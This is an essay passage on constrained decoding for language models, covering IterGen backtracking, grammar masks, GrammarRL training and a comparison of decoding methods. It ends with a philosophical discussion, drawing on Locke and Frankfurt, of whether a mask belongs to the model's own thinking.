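*IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024) lets developers check things that a grammar can't easily express. A grammar can ensure that a database query is well formed, but the query may still name a column that doesn't exist. The model writes until it finishes a unit such as a column name, and a program checks the result. If the check fails, the software goes back to before the name and the model tries again.

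In the query tests, the software always picked the most likely token, so a simple retry would have produced the same wrong name. IterGen therefore multiplies the probability of each token it has backtracked over by (1 − γ)^n, where n is the number of times it has backtracked over that token. The query tests used γ = 0.7, which makes the multiplier 0.3 after one backtrack and 0.09 after two. Across nine models, the average share of correct queries rose from about 35 percent with a grammar mask to about 42 percent with IterGen. Ugare and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can distort the model's probabilities.

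The IterGen paper also tests whether IterGen can stop models from revealing private email addresses they may have seen in training. Each of nine models revealed between 45 and 67 addresses without IterGen and none with it. If a model wrote out an address before the software deleted it, the software was clearly censoring text that already existed.

When IterGen goes back to delete an address, it also restores the KV cache to the earlier point, so the network keeps no record of the address. A person who deletes a sentence, by contrast, usually remembers writing it. Hidden states from before the address remain and might contain signs that it was coming. The software keeps the deleted tokens and their probabilities because it needs them to apply the penalty.

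### Leaving only a score

With a token mask, the model scores the forbidden token but never processes it as input. A longer forbidden text can still begin if its first token could also begin something valid. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) had Qwen2.5-32B-Coder write game scripts in a language that doesn't allow comments. In one failure, the model wrote a slash, apparently to start a comment with two slashes. The parser accepted the first slash as a division sign but didn't allow a second, and the model kept writing similar lines of arithmetic until it reached the length limit. AdapTrack might have gone back and removed the slash, but with hard masking the model has to continue from it.

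Training could prevent the forbidden token from getting a high score. *GrammarRL* trains a model while the mask is on. For each input, the model writes four valid candidates. A frozen copy of the original model scores each one without a mask, based on how likely the candidate is given the input and how likely the input is given the candidate, which penalises candidates that leave out information. Training favours candidates that score above the average of the other three.

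This training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained model under the same mask, across three tasks and three model sizes. In one example from Gloss, the task of turning English sentences into sign-language labels, the untrained model started with "THE", which it gave a probability of 0.82. The grammar then allowed only labels beginning with those letters, so the model had to write "THEREFORE-DESC", using tokens to which it gave almost no probability. The trained model avoided this.

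However, the mask stays on after training, and the paper doesn't report how much probability the trained model still gives to forbidden tokens. The results show that the model's answers under the mask improved, but not that it had stopped favouring forbidden text. Researchers could check this by recording the unmasked probability of forbidden tokens before and after training.

Even if training made "It" very unlikely and the network learned not to say "It depends", it might still represent that the answer depends on nationality. In Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues found words that were active in the middle layers but that the models never wrote.

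### Same answers, different histories

The table compares what the methods would do in the three-digit example. The third row shows a hypothetical model trained to give exactly the right probabilities.

| Method | Probability of 100 | Forbidden strings written per accepted string |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1/3 | 1.67 on average |
| Exact conditioning, one digit at a time | 1/3 | None |
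| Model trained to match exact conditioning | 1/3 | None |
| AdapTrack, first run | 5/18 | None, but it may abandon a string it has started |
| Hard masking | 1/2 | None |

The first three methods produce the same strings at the same rates, so no number of outputs could show which one a system used. We therefore can't tell from the output distribution alone whether the system suppressed a forbidden text or never had one. Rejection sampling usually takes longer, so response times might reveal its use, but they aren't part of the output distribution. A difference in the outputs also doesn't show that one method wrote forbidden text, since hard masking and exact conditioning give different probabilities and neither writes any.

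### A mask that changes nothing

Nguyen and colleagues note that a mask leaves the probability of the correct answer unchanged if every token it removes along the way already had zero probability. When the feasible mass is close to 1, the mask has a small effect at each step, but these effects can add up. If the feasible mass is 0.999 at each of 100 steps, an unmasked reply stays within the grammar about 90 percent of the time (0.999^100), so the mask needs to change at most about one reply in ten. Reddy and colleagues prove a more general limit on how much a mask can change the average score, and this limit also tightens as the feasible mass rises.

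Current models usually write valid code without help, so Li, Rahili and Zhao's software checks each token only after drawing it, as in opportunistic masking. On a grammar that kept changing, it produced 7.6 tokens per second, compared with 2.0 for the faster of two methods that built complete masks.

The number of tokens a mask allows does not determine how much it changes the model's output. *Decode-Time Grammars* measures the freedom a mask leaves by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step. By this measure, a mask that allows only a closing brace leaves zero bits of freedom, but it changes nothing if the model was certain to write that brace anyway. Forbidding a single token leaves almost complete freedom, yet it can change the whole reply if that token was the most likely one.

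Philosophers have discussed similar cases involving people. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see. The door is locked, but when he wakes he is happy to stay and doesn't try to leave. Locke says the man stays voluntarily, even though he couldn't have left.

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt described a man called Black who wants another man, Jones, to do something. Black will intervene only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible for what he did even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

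These cases suggest that removing an alternative doesn't by itself explain what someone does. If a model would have written "yes" anyway, a mask that permits only "yes" or "no" doesn't explain its answer or make the answer any less its own. There was no likely continuation for the mask to suppress. The mask is more like Locke's locked door than like Black, because it is always in place, whereas Black watches for signs of a decision. The comparison doesn't apply when the model was about to write "It", which the mask would block. It also doesn't show that a model is willing or responsible in the way a person is.

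### The network alone or the network with its software

A mask acts on the thinker from outside if the thinker is the network alone, but it is part of how the thinker's thoughts form if the thinker also includes the decoding software.

The best reason for choosing the network alone is that it computes the same hidden states and scores for a question with or without a mask. Anything it represents about visas or nationality is in those states. The parser only checks which tokens fit the grammar, so it would treat "yes" the same way whatever the question was about.

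The case for including the software is that the network can't write a sentence by itself. The software has to choose each token, so a long calculation depends on both. If choosing tokens is part of the thinking, it is hard to exclude the mask, which helps determine the choice. In a related argument from 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers claimed that a notebook could be part of the mind of a man with memory loss who relies on it, because it does for him what memory does for other people.

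One objection is that generating text always requires some way of choosing tokens but doesn't require a mask. Counting the mask as part of the system seems more reasonable when it is a permanent part of a product than when a customer attaches a schema to a single request, because the schema then seems more like a restriction someone else has imposed.

| Question | Network alone | Network with its software |
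|---|---|---|
| Did a deleted draft exist? | Yes | Yes |
| What stopped it from reaching the user? | Something outside the thinker | The thinker itself |
| Does the thinker keep a record of it? | No | Yes, if the software stores one, as IterGen does |
| Under a mask, is the thinker disposed to say "It depends"? | Yes | No |
| Did the words after a masked "It" exist as text? | No | No |
| Did an idle mask change the answer? | No | No |

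Which forward passes ran and what they computed determine whether a draft or a hidden state existed, wherever we draw the boundary. But the boundary does determine whether deleting a draft is outside interference or something more like a person changing their mind, and moving it reverses the conclusion about dispositions.

If training had removed the network's disposition to say "It depends" and made the mask unnecessary, the thinker would lack that disposition on both views.
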